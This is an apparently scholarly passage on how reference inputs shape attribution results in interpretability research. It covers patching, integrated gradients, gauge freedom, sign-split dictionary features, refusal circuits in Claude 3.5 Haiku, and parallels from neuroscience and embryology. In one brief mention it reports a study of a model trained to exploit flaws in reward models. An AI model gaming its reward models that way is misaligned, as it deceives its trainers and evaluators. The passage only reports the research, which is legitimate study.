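*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger case for using the mask as the reference input in a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. During training, masks appear at every position, so the model learns to treat them as missing information. Models that write one token at a time, as most chatbots do, have no token trained this way.

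### A corrupted prompt as the reference

Inside language models, researchers often use a second prompt as the reference. Activation patching, the counterfactual ablation described earlier, copies one component's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt, but testing every connection of GPT-2 small this way is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying a difference by a slope:

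estimated change in loss = (z′ − z) × slope of the loss at the clean prompt

Here z and z′ are a connection's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is essentially gradient times input with a reference, and that it has the same problem with flat slopes. If the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own normal output, the slope at the clean prompt is zero, so every connection scores zero. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over five points between the two prompts' embeddings. On six tasks, its circuits reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as those from plain EAP.

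The reference input used to represent absence differs from task to task. To explain why GPT-2 completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", Hanna and colleagues replace "Tirana" with another capital, such as "Brasilia", so the reference favours a different answer. In the task with Mary and John, they change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves the two original names about equally likely. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changes only the identifier in the final question for one task, but substitutes an unrelated sum for arithmetic.

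*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers ten ways to corrupt a prompt. It warns against using paraphrases, because if both prompts have the same answer, attribution patching has no difference to explain. A method's name may not specify the reference input either. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) writes the EAP score as activation times slope. Apart from the sign, this matches Hanna and colleagues' formula only if z′ is zero.

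An edge in an attribution graph also measures an effect relative to zero activity of the source feature. Integrated gradients would give the same edges, since the slopes are constant once the method has frozen attention, but a different reference would change them. In the invented example for the Jordan prompt, a "can't answer" feature received 4 from the chat-format features and −5 from the "known answer" features. If the Batkin prompt is the reference instead, with the same connecting weights, and the chat-format features are equally active on both prompts, their edge drops from 4 to 0. This removes the edge that justifies the words "by default". The "known answer" features were 28% as active for Batkin as for Jordan, so their edge becomes −5 × (1 − 0.28) = −3.6.

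### How far methods disagree

Some disagreement comes from approximation alone. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP's estimates with actual patching. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to non-linear computation in later layers rather than at the patched component. They add a correction,

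½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output. In the example f = xy, moving from (4, 2) to (0, 0) lowers the score by 8, but the slopes at (4, 2) predict a fall of 16. The correction is +8, which makes the estimate exact. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the estimate, here 0.5, as a warning signal. When it approaches 1, the estimate may be far too large or have the wrong sign. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

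Two methods can also disagree when they use the same pair of prompts. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which multiplies the same activation difference by a differently computed slope. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for one task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

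Even when calculated exactly, patching effects can vary widely between prompts of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* when they computed the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They conclude that a component's importance depends on both the clean prompt and the corrupted one, so it is not a fixed property of the component. Changing the data, the corruption or the settings often led to very different circuits.

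Attribution methods can also add patterns. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences with random labels, so no token or position carried information about the label. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. The networks may have learned some of these biases, but six methods applied to the same networks produced different biases, so part of the pattern must come from the methods.

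### Doing without a corrupted prompt

Because attribution results depend on the corrupted prompt, some researchers have looked for methods that do not need one. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute slopes for 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and look for directions that the examples share. They then rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. On GPT-2 small, the ranking did about as well as EAP and its variants. On the Mary and John task, its top ten components all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

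The method still uses a contrast, though, because it often takes the slopes of the difference between the correct completion's logit and an incorrect one's. Zhang and colleagues also test their rankings by patching in activations from corrupted prompts. Because the method ranks components rather than assigning them shares that add up to an output, it can identify which components matter for refusing but not how much of a refusal each one accounts for.

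### The reference as part of the question

One can also defend references without claiming that any of them is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that people blame an event on a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Zhang and Wang similarly describe the purpose of patching as finding the components that account for the difference between two matched inputs. On this view, the reference specifies which question an attribution answers. "Why did Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 'Basketball'?" could mean "rather than apologising, as it did for Michael Batkin" or "rather than 'Tennis', as it would for a tennis player". The two explanations can differ without conflicting, since recognition of a familiar name should receive much of the attribution in the first case but little in the second, where both athletes are familiar.

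This defence explains much of the disagreement between references, and it is consistent with Miller and colleagues' advice to match an ablation to the research question. It also explains the problem with the blood sugar reading. A doctor wants to know why this patient is at greater risk than someone with a normal level, but a reference of zero compares the patient with someone in the same condition.

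But the defence applies only to references that express a contrast somebody wants explained. A prompt about Batkin does this, but an embedding of all zeros corresponds to no text, so it is unclear what the contrast would be. The defence also does not justify poor approximations, which give a wrong answer to whatever question the researcher asked. Méloux and colleagues' results remain a problem for anyone who claims that a circuit is how a model performs a task in general, because that claim leaves out the contrast on which the circuit depends.

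If the reference input is a prompt that the model refuses, every explanation of an answer will start from a refusal and identify what moved the model away from it. The refusal is the starting point because the researcher chose that prompt, so the attribution provides no separate evidence that refusing is the model's default.

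## How the choice of reference turns inhibition into excitation

An explanation of the toy refusal circuit can start from an answer just as easily as from a refusal. Let U stand for unfamiliarity, so that U is 1 when the model does not recognise the name and 0 when it does. Then K = 1 − U, and

r = 3 − 5K = 3 − 5(1 − U) = −2 + 5U

Someone who uses r = 3 − 5K will report that the model refuses by default and recognition inhibits the refusal, while someone who uses r = −2 + 5U will report that it answers by default and unfamiliarity excites a refusal. Comparing the circuit's outputs for known and unknown names gives no reason to prefer either description, because both formulas give −2 for a known name and 3 for an unknown one.

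Zero ablation seems to confirm whichever description the researcher started with. Setting K to zero gives r = 3 for every name, so the model refuses even for Michael Jordan. Setting U to zero gives r = −2 for every name, so the model answers even for Michael Batkin, who does not exist. The results differ because U = 0 means K = 1, so the two experiments set the same quantity to opposite ends of its range.

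Attributions reverse in the same way. If the reference is K = 0, recognition contributes −5 to the refusal score for Jordan and nothing for Batkin, so a graph built on K has a negative edge on the Jordan prompt. If the reference is K = 1, unfamiliarity contributes 5 for Batkin and nothing for Jordan, so a graph built on U has a positive edge on the Batkin prompt. The scores for the two names differ by 5 in both cases.

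### Ablations under a change of coding

The other ablations give the same result in both codings. If a share p of the names is known, the mean of K is p and the mean of U is 1 − p, and

3 − 5p = −2 + 5(1 − p)

Resampling and counterfactual ablation both copy a value from another prompt, and that prompt's U carries exactly the same information as its K. If v is the optimal constant for K, then 1 − v is the optimal constant for U. The results of these ablations still depend on the prompts, but not on whether the researcher calls the variable "known" or "unknown".

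Mean ablation is the least robust of the four, because it gives the same result only if one variable is a linear function of the other. Suppose the circuit stores Q = K² and computes r = 3 − 5√Q, which again gives −2 and 3. If half the names are known, the mean of K is 0.5, and mean ablation of K gives r = 0.5, a refusal. The mean of Q is also 0.5, but its square root is about 0.71, so mean ablation of Q gives r = −0.54, an answer. Layers often apply non-linear functions to earlier signals, so replacing a signal by its mean before such a function can give a different result from replacing it afterwards.

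| Ablation | K stored as 2K | K stored as 1 − K | K stored as K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Same result | Reversed | Same result |
| Mean | Same result | Same result | Can change |
| Resample, counterfactual or optimal | Same result | Same result | Same result |

### The same picture on two scales

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated a similar reversal in image classifiers. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network kept all the weights of the first, and only the biases in the first layer changed, according to

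b₂ = b₁ − w·m

where w is a neuron's weights and m is the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every digit, and their slopes were also the same.

For example, if a neuron has one input, with a weight of 2 and a bias of 1, a pixel of 0.75 produces 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5. In the shifted network the pixel is −0.25 and the bias is 3, so the result is again 2 × (−0.25) + 3 = 2.5. But gradient times input attributes 1.5 to the pixel in the original network and −0.5 in the shifted one, so the same pixel appears to excite the neuron in the first and inhibit it in the second.

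On the digits, gradient times input gave different heat maps for the two networks, as did integrated gradients measured from zero. Integrated gradients measured from a black image gave the same map for both, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which shifts along with the inputs. In the toy circuit, "an unknown name" is a reference of this kind because it is written as K = 0 in one coding and U = 1 in the other, whereas zero means an unknown name in the first coding and a known name in the second.

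Describing the reference as an input instead of a number therefore removes the dependence on coding, at least for simple changes of scale. The reference is still not neutral, and a more elaborate change of coding can still affect the result. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to the images instead of shifting every pixel by the same amount, the pattern appeared in the heat maps even with the black reference. It did not appear with a method that derives its reference from how pixels and outputs vary together, because adding the same pattern to every image does not change that relationship.

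### Reference categories and gauges

Statisticians face the same choice whenever a regression includes categories. Suppose that smokers in a sample have an average blood pressure of 130 and non-smokers 120. With non-smokers as the reference category, the constant is 120 and smoking adds 10, while with smokers as the reference, the constant is 130 and not smoking subtracts 10. Using smokers as the reference doesn't imply that people smoke by default.

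Including both categories shows where the ambiguity comes from. Write the refusal score as

r = c + aK + bU

Every name is either known or unknown, so the data impose only two conditions on the three numbers, c + a = −2 and c + b = 3. Any value of c satisfies both if a = −2 − c and b = 3 − c.

| Extra condition | Constant c | Weight a on "known" | Weight b on "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown names are the reference | 3 | −5 | 0 |
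| Known names are the reference | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| The two weights sum to zero | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| The weights average zero on a list with 80% known names | −1 | −1 | 4 |

The difference b − a is 5 in every row.

*Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) uses an example with this structure to introduce software for models of DNA, RNA and protein sequences. A sequence of one letter, A or B, has activity 0 for A and 2 for B. The constant and the weights for A and B can then be z, −z and 2 − z for any number z. If the two weights must sum to zero, the only solution is 1, −1 and 1, and the constant is the average activity of the two sequences.

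Geneticists call this a gauge freedom, a term borrowed from physics. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a direction in which a model's parameters can change without changing any prediction. No amount of data can determine where the parameters lie along such a direction, and differences along it have no biological meaning. "Fixing the gauge" means adding a condition that selects one set of parameters, as each row of the table does.

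Posfai and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how strongly the bacterial protein CRP binds to different DNA sequences. In the wild-type gauge, the constant is the binding strength of a chosen natural sequence, and the weights are the effects of mutations away from it. In the zero-sum gauge, the constant is the average binding strength over all sequences. In the maximum gauge, it is the value for the strongest-binding sequence, so no letter can have a positive weight, and someone who saw only this gauge would see only inhibition. The difference between the weights of two letters at the same position is the same in all three gauges.

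A second example is a model of how well variants of a small protein domain, GB1, bind to an antibody, based on measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions. On a logarithmic scale, the model gives the natural protein a score of −0.21 and the average random variant −4.68, which means roughly 20 times less binding. Relative to the average variant, the natural amino acids add 2.32 individually and 2.15 through pairs that work well together, so one could say that these proteins fail to bind by default and that the right amino acids excite binding. If the natural protein is the reference instead, the model's constant is −0.21 and mutations lower the score on average, so binding looks like the default and mutations appear to inhibit it.

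The choice of gauge can also change how much interaction a model appears to contain. *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019) lists the most frequent, the least frequent and the wild-type state as possible references for models of pairs of positions, and notes that a common measure of how strongly two positions interact depends on which reference is used. According to *Revealing evolutionary constraints on proteins through sequence analysis* (2018), the zero-sum gauge attributes as little as possible to these interactions, while a reference sequence makes the effects of mutations easier to interpret.

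All gauges are equally accurate only if the model is complete. When Posfai and colleagues deleted every pair term from the GB1 model, the choice of reference affected the predictions. Versions simplified around a particular group of high-binding sequences were far more accurate for that group than the version simplified around the overall average, which did best on random sequences. Researchers also simplify attribution graphs, keeping the strongest edges and dropping the rest. A graph that uses refused prompts as its reference may therefore be a better summary of what happens near those prompts and a worse one elsewhere. Posfai and colleagues extend the warning to deep networks, observing that attribution methods often amount to simple additive models that approximate a network locally, and that such models also have gauge freedoms.

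### Prompts without a name

The formulas r = 3 − 5K and r = −2 + 5U give the same score whether a prompt mentions a known or an unknown name, because U is always 1 − K in these cases. They can give different scores when a prompt mentions no name, if U means "an unfamiliar name is present" rather than "no familiar name is present". K and U are then both 0, so the first formula gives a score of 3 and the model refuses, while the second gives −2 and the model answers.

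In the general form r = c + aK + bU, the constant c is now the nameless prompt's score. Measuring that score shows how much of the difference between the other two prompts comes from inhibition and how much from excitation, which was otherwise a choice of wording. If the score is 3, inhibition from recognition accounts for the whole difference. If it is −2, excitation from unfamiliarity does, and at 0.5 the two contribute equally.

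The measurement still relies on a convention because it treats the absence of a name as the absence of a signal. A network might have a separate feature N for "no name here". Then K + U + N = 1 on every prompt, and the constant is arbitrary again. Ruling this out would require checking that no such feature affects the refusal.

The published graphs of the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku all use prompts with names. A test without names would need care, since the "known answer" features also respond to familiar topics. For example, a question about the capital of France would activate them even though it names no person.

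The Haiku researchers ran a test of this kind on another model, the one trained to exploit flaws in reward models. They presented 100 short questions and statements, each with and without chat formatting. A feature related to those flaws was active on all 100 prompts with the formatting and on one of the 100 without it. The same experiment would work for the "can't answer" features, using questions on which "known answer" is inactive.

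The "unknown name" group gets its inputs from the name itself, so it is presumably inactive when a prompt contains no name. If recognizing a name switches the group off, it is on by default relative to prompts with names but off by default relative to all chats.

Ferrando and colleagues' choice of features limits what a prompt without a name could reveal about Gemma 2. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens, to make sure that their features were specific to names. Both the "known" and the "unknown" feature are therefore inactive on most text, and neither is simply the complement of the other. But a refusal default would need a feature that is active almost everywhere and that familiar names switch off. The filter would have removed such a feature, so its absence from their results is not evidence that Gemma lacks one.

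Outputs can also break the symmetry, because a model can decline to answer in several ways. Che and Li sorted responses into six categories, only one of which counts as a substantive answer. The others include explicit refusal, rejection of the name or premise, admission of uncertainty and claimed inability. Suppressing "known answer" on the Jordan prompt led to words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the usual apology. This shows that recognition supports answering, but it is weaker evidence that recognition was inhibiting an apology that would otherwise have appeared.

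### One signed feature or two unsigned ones

Transcoders and most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activations, so they cannot represent both directions of a quantity with a single feature. The separate features for "known" and "unknown" in the published dictionaries could come from this constraint, so they don't prove that the model has two separate signals.

Let s be 1 for a familiar name, −1 for an unfamiliar one and 0 without a name, and let

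r = 0.5 − 2.5s

This gives the usual scores of −2 and 3. A dictionary limited to non-negative numbers has to write s as K − U, where K is the positive part of s and U is the size of its negative part. The formula becomes

r = 0.5 − 2.5K + 2.5U

The attribution graph would show recognition inhibiting the refusal and unfamiliarity exciting it, although the model has only one signal.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "sign splitting" and warns that it can break one coherent direction into two features that are never active together. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that three common types of sparse autoencoder have the restriction built in, and that it may either split a direction into two features or lose one side of it. The paper's alternative keeps the activations with the largest absolute values. In one example, a single feature was positive for "man"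 and negative for "woman". In tests on four language models, this design reconstructed the internal values more accurately than the standard ones and did better on probing and steering tasks.

"Known" and "unknown" in Haiku do not appear to be exact halves of one signal. If they were, they should never be active for the same name at the same position, and raising one should have much the same effect as lowering the other. But both groups were active on the Batkin prompt, and on the Jordan prompt suppressing "known answer" changed the output while raising "unknown name" did not. Each label covers a group of features, though, so some pairs of features could still be halves of one signal. Training the kind of dictionary that Zhu and colleagues propose on the same model would show which pairs merge.

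Forbidding negative activations does have one useful consequence, which is that it gives the sign of a weight a definite meaning. Without a fixed activation function, a minus sign can move around. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) points out that two adjacent layers with only non-positive weights are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights, provided that one replaces the activation function σ between them with its point reflection:

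σ′(z) = −σ(−z)

For ReLU, the reflected function returns negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero, so its units are never positive. A network of inhibitory weights between ordinary units is therefore equivalent to a network of excitatory weights between reflected ones. In a model that uses ReLU, training has fixed this choice for the model's own neurons, while the designer of the dictionary has made it for features.

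### Releasing a refusal or causing one

Thresholds can also distinguish the two accounts. Suppose familiarity runs from 0 to 1, and the "known" feature is active above 0.7 and the "unknown" feature below 0.3. A moderately famous name at 0.5 activates neither. A circuit that refuses unless the "known" feature stops it will refuse this name, while a circuit that answers unless the "unknown" feature stops it will answer. One could test names ranging from obscure to famous and compare the point where refusals end with the points where each feature turns on or off.

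None of the names in the Haiku study is an example of this middle case. Both accounts predict the model's refusal to answer about Josh Batson, whose name activated only "unknown name" features, and its answer about Andrej Karpathy, whose name activated some "known answer" features.

The steering experiment on the Karpathy prompt comes closer to a test. The model declined once the researchers had suppressed "known answer" strongly enough. It looks as if "known answer" had been holding back a refusal, but pushing it below zero can also cause a refusal that would not occur if it were merely at zero.

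Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives −5 from "known answer". In one version of the circuit, it also receives 4 from the chat format. In another, it has no other input.

| "Known answer" multiplied by | Input with a chat-format push of 4 | Input without that push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | −1, inactive | −5, inactive |
| 0 | 4, active | 0, inactive |
| −2 | 14, active | 10, active |

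Only the middle row distinguishes the two circuits. In the last row, a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive input, so the refusal feature becomes active even if nothing else supports it. If setting the activation to zero has a weak effect, the researchers may have found only part of the recognition signal, or there may have been no constant input towards refusal for that signal to suppress.

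### What finetuning added

Training history might also decide between the two descriptions. The behavior arose through inhibition if finetuning added a constant push towards refusal and then let recognition cancel it, and through excitation if finetuning connected unfamiliarity to refusal. One could check by comparing the connections before and after finetuning.

Ferrando and colleagues found their features in Gemma 2 with a dictionary trained on the base model, and steering with them changed refusals in the chat model. They conclude that finetuning probably reused a mechanism the base model already had for recognising names. As expected, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often. If the features existed before finetuning, finetuning must have changed what depends on them, but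 the steering results do not show which connections it changed.

The answer may well be both. Suppose that before finetuning, r is −2 for all names in a chat, so the model always guesses, and that finetuning has to raise r to 3 for unknown names. The table lists three ways to do this in the equation r = c + aK + bU.

| Change during finetuning | To the constant | To the weight on "known" | To the weight on "unknown" |
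|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition only | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Excitation only | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Smallest total change | +1.67 | −1.67 | +3.33 |

"Smallest" means the lowest sum of squared changes, about 16.7 in the last row compared with 50 and 25 in the others. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared error reaches the solution nearest to its starting point, so it would produce the last row. Posfai and colleagues prove a related result, that a penalty on squared parameters during fitting selects one gauge.

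That solution includes a push towards refusal on every chat, inhibition by recognition and excitation by unfamiliarity. The edges in the Haiku graphs have the same signs. A transformer is far from a linear model with three parameters, so the match is only suggestive. Still, it means that finding inhibition and excitation together should not be surprising, that neither has to be the main mechanism, and that the edge from the chat format could be a by-product of how training spreads its changes.

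### A language model trained to subtract

All these tests detect whether inhibition is present in a given network, which is a separate question from whether the task requires it. An experiment on small language models shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ.

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, worked with an architecture called a Backpack. It gives every word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, called senses, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. In the original design the weights come from a softmax and are never negative. Context can select a sense or ignore it, but it cannot count against it. Skianis and colleagues replaced each set of weights with a difference,

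weights = softmax(first scores) − λ × softmax(second scores)

where λ is a learned number, so a sense can now have a negative weight.

The word "bank" shows the effect of this freedom. Changing the sentence from one about a river to one about finance raised the weight of the word's finance sense from 0.33 to 0.46 and lowered the weight of its river sense from −0.10 to −0.50. In the original design, the same change raised the finance sense's weight from 0.09 to 0.36 but barely changed the river sense's, from 0.07 to 0.06. Both models favour the right meaning, but this one mostly inhibits the river sense, while the original excites the finance sense.

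Skianis and colleagues then removed the inhibition from trained models by setting all negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest so that each set kept its original total.

| Model size | Perplexity with inhibition | After removing inhibition | Trained without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 23.5 | 350 | 24.6 |
| 170 million | 23.2 | 252 | 23.8 |
| 350 million | 20.0 | 376 | 20.5 |

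Removing inhibition from the finished model ruins it, yet a model trained without inhibition is only about one point worse at the smallest size and half a point worse at the largest. Skianis and colleagues attribute this to the senses and the positive weights adapting to the subtraction during training. Negative weights made up 45% of the total weight in the smallest model, so setting them to zero left a combination of parts that had not occurred in training. Deleting biases from a trained image classifier had a similar effect, although networks trained without biases did nearly as well as networks trained with them.

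The damage was slightly smaller after words with eight or more meanings than after words with only one, and larger after punctuation and word fragments than after either. This does not fit the idea that inhibition exists to suppress wrong meanings, as with "bank". Negative weights alone were not enough to help, since another way of producing them gave a perplexity of 24.7, no better than the original design. Adding the two softmax terms instead of subtracting them recovered 28% of the improvement, so most of it depends on the subtraction.

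The comparison concerns inhibition in one layer. The transformer that computes the weights can still subtract elsewhere, because its matrices contain negative numbers. For this reason, Skianis and colleagues also expected signed attention to bring little benefit in an ordinary transformer, and the measured difference was small, with a perplexity of 21.00 instead of 21.09.

They also constructed a task that a single set of non-negative weights cannot solve. Given two tokens with vectors u and v, the model has to output 1.5u − 0.5v, which no weighted average of u and v can equal. With one sense per token, the original design had a squared error that stayed at 0.275, while the signed version reached zero. With two senses per token, non-negative weights can solve the task if the minus sign is in the stored vectors instead. Each token stores 1.5 times its vector as one sense and −0.5 times its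 vector as the other, and the model reads the positive sense of the first token and the negative sense of the second. Training did not find this solution with two senses, but with sixteen the error of the original design fell to 0.002.

Both networks compute the same subtraction, but inspecting their weights would reveal inhibition in only one. Similarly, two chat models could refuse and answer in the same cases even if only one used inhibition. Setting Haiku's recognition features to zero would test whether it relies on them to hold back refusals. Testing whether a model needs such inhibition to decline questions about strangers would require training one without it.

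## Default states in neurons, brain imaging, embryos and theories of causation

Neuroscientists, embryologists and philosophers of causation used the words "default" and "resting state" long before anyone applied them to language models. Experiments could show that some of their claims about defaults are false. Knowing what those experiments remove and what they leave in place helps us work out what a similar claim about a transformer would need.

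### Neurons that rest and neurons that fire unprompted

A nerve cell that receives no input usually keeps a steady voltage across its membrane, with the inside about 70 millivolts below the outside. This resting potential is a balance between ions. Potassium leaking out pulls the voltage towards about −90 millivolts, and sodium leaking in pulls it towards about +60. If these were the only two ions, the voltage would settle at

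V = (−90 × p + 60 × s) / (p + s)

where p and s measure how easily potassium and sodium cross the membrane. If potassium crosses seven times as easily, V is about −71. When a small disturbance raises the voltage to −65, more potassium flows out than sodium flows in, and the voltage falls back. A larger disturbance makes the cell fire, after which it returns to rest. The resting potential is therefore a stable fixed point, and physiologists can find it by blocking the cell's inputs and waiting.

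Even at rest, a neuron constantly uses energy to run molecular pumps that keep potassium inside the cell and sodium outside. If the pumps stop, the concentrations slowly even out and the voltage drifts towards zero, so −70 millivolts is the default of a living cell with working pumps.

Other neurons fire in a repeating cycle when undisturbed, so they never settle at one voltage. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select movements, send much of their output through the inner part of the globus pallidus. Neurons there fire dozens of times a second while an animal sits still, and neurons of this type can keep firing after experimenters block signals from other cells.

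The steady firing of pallidal neurons inhibits cells in the thalamus that would otherwise help to drive movement. Most neurons in the striatum are usually quiet, but when they become active, they inhibit the pallidal neurons and so reduce the inhibition of the thalamus, which physiologists call disinhibition. Eye movements depend on a similar mechanism. Neurons in the substantia nigra fire steadily and pause just before the eyes jump to a target.

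Release from inhibition does not by itself make a thalamic cell fire, because the cell also needs excitation, for instance from the cortex. Likewise, removing inhibition from the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku can produce a refusal only if something else promotes refusal.

Pallidal neurons differ from the language model in two ways. They release a transmitter that inhibits the thalamus, so the sign of their signal is chemical and renaming the variables would not change it. They also produce their activity spontaneously, whereas the chat-format features need a prompt in chat format.

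### Rest as a baseline for the whole brain

Brain imaging studies often subtract activity in a control condition from activity during a task. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* describes how such studies treat rest as a "passive null condition". Researchers who use this subtraction assume that adding a mental process leaves the others unchanged, so they should find only increases. In *A default mode of brain function*, Raichle and Snyder (2007) recall that their group kept finding decreases, even when the control condition was lying still with closed eyes. The decreases almost always included the posterior cingulate and the neighbouring precuneus, whatever the task.

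The sign of such a change depends on the reference. Activity in these areas is lower during tasks than at rest, which can be described as tasks reducing it from its resting level or as rest increasing it from its task level. In 1998 a referee objected that the group could not rule out the second description, and the journal rejected the paper.

To settle the matter, the group looked for a definition of activation that did not compare rest with a task. When a region briefly becomes more active, its blood supply increases more than its use of oxygen. The percentage of delivered oxygen that the tissue uses, called the oxygen extraction fraction, therefore falls, and a temporary local fall indicates activation. For example, if blood delivers 10 units of oxygen and the tissue uses 4, the fraction is 40%. During activation, delivery might rise to 13 units and use to only 4.2, which lowers the fraction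 to 32%.

In their 2001 paper, Raichle and colleagues used PET, which measures blood flow and oxygen use in absolute terms, to scan two groups of people at rest. They compared the areas that become less active during tasks with the rest of the brain. The fraction of oxygen taken from the blood did not differ significantly between them, so they concluded that rest had not activated these areas. They inferred that the areas are continuously active and become less so when a task temporarily needs the resources.

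A low extraction fraction in the posterior cingulate would have counted against this conclusion. Parts of the visual cortex did depart from the baseline, with a raised extraction fraction. *Evaluation of Functional Connectivity in the Brain Using Positron Emission Tomography* explains that closing the eyes usually deactivates this region. Lying with closed eyes is therefore not a baseline for every part of the brain, by the group's own definition.

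The test has another weakness, which Raichle and Snyder mention in a footnote. If a region stays more active for a long time, its extraction fraction gradually returns towards the earlier level. Several minutes of daydreaming might therefore keep a region more active without this measure detecting it. Raichle and Snyder call such activity "sustained" rather than "activated", so part of the disagreement is about words. In a more recent PET study, *Oxygen extraction fraction is not uniform in human brain* (2023), Ito, Ibaraki and colleagues also dispute the premise that the fraction is uniform. How much this matters depends on which regions differ and by how much.

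Morcom and Fletcher, in *Does the brain have a baseline?* (2007), object to giving rest any special status. In a passage quoted in the blog post *resisting resting state* (Neurocritic, 2007), they identify three ideas behind the default mode. One is that rest is an absolute baseline against which researchers should judge every other state. According to *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?*, Morcom and Fletcher see no evidence that the brain's energy use at rest matters for the study of cognition.

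A brain region that receives 10 units of oxygen and uses 4 has the same extraction fraction as one that receives 5 and uses 2, although the first uses twice as much. Raichle and Snyder themselves report that blood flow and oxygen use at rest differ nearly fourfold between grey and white matter. The uniform extraction fraction shows that supply matches demand everywhere, but not that what people think about in a scanner is more basic than what they think about while reading.

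Raichle and Snyder reply that imaging research will run out of questions if it ignores physiology, and that the brain's ongoing activity uses far more energy than its responses to tasks. This is a good argument for studying ongoing activity, but a weaker one for calling rest the baseline, since that activity continues in other conditions too. *Unrest at rest* (2007) reports that activity in distant brain regions rises and falls together even under anaesthesia, another possible baseline.

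Researchers cannot settle the question with functional MRI, the more common scanning method, because its signal drifts and they can compare only states that are close together in time. Only differences between its measurements are informative, as with the logits of a language model.

### Embryonic cells left alone

In an early frog embryo, cells in the outer layer can become either skin or nervous tissue. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold published experiments on newts that seemed to show that these cells need a signal to become nervous tissue. They moved a small region, now called the organizer, from one embryo to the belly side of another. A second nervous system formed there, partly from host cells that would normally have become skin. When biologists grew pieces of the outer layer in isolation, the pieces also became skin, so skin looked like the default.

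In the late 1980s, biologists took such pieces apart and kept the cells separate for several hours. The cells became nervous tissue because separating them dilutes BMP4, a protein that cells in an intact piece send one another and that makes them become skin. Blocking the receptors for BMP4's family of proteins made intact pieces neural, while adding BMP4 to separated cells made them skin. The organizer secretes proteins such as noggin and chordin, which bind BMP4 and stop it from working. This is the default model of neural induction, in which cells become neural unless a signal prevents it.

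Both the old and the new experiments left the cells "alone". A piece of tissue without an organizer receives no signals from outside, but its cells still signal to their neighbours. When biologists isolated single cells instead of pieces of tissue, the default changed from skin to nerve.

Later experiments on frogs showed that separating the cells activates a pathway inside them that growth factors called FGFs also use, and that blocking this pathway prevents the neural outcome. This closely parallels Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and inserting misleading information, because an operation meant to remove one signal switched on another. In chick embryos, blocking BMP was not enough to make all outer-layer cells neural. Many biologists therefore accept that BMP holds back the neural fate but doubt that cells reach it without any signal.

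### Inertial behavior

Maudlin (2004), in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, proposes a general explanation of why people think in terms of defaults. Newton's first law describes how a body moves if nothing acts on it, and the second describes how forces change that motion. Maudlin calls laws with this division quasi-Newtonian, and argues that they make causes easy to identify. Suppose a particle P is at rest, forces act only over tiny distances, and only particle Q comes close before P starts to move. We can then conclude that Q caused the movement without knowing whether another particle would have hit P if Q had missed.

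Some systems have no such laws. In the Game of Life, each square on a grid is occupied or empty, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. An occupied square has no natural tendency to stay occupied, so the cause of its next state is the whole three-by-three pattern. Maudlin also imagines a version in which a coin toss decides the outcome for each of the 512 possible patterns. Two people could know all the outcomes and still disagree about whether a particular square was one of the causes.

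People often find inertial behavior in a coarser description of a system even when the basic laws lack it. We expect a computer to carry on with its program until someone presses a key, and a body to stay alive until something kills it. Maudlin adds that philosophers tend to think a neuron is silent until signals make it fire. He does not defend this view as physiology and says spontaneous firing would undermine it. The pallidal neurons fire spontaneously, so their silence needs a cause.

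A situation may have several coarse descriptions. Maudlin describes a case where someone catches a ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. If we consider the window alone, the ball was a threat and the catcher stopped it. If we treat the window and wall as one system, a "protected window", the ball was never a threat and there was nothing to prevent. The two descriptions agree about what would have happened in every case.

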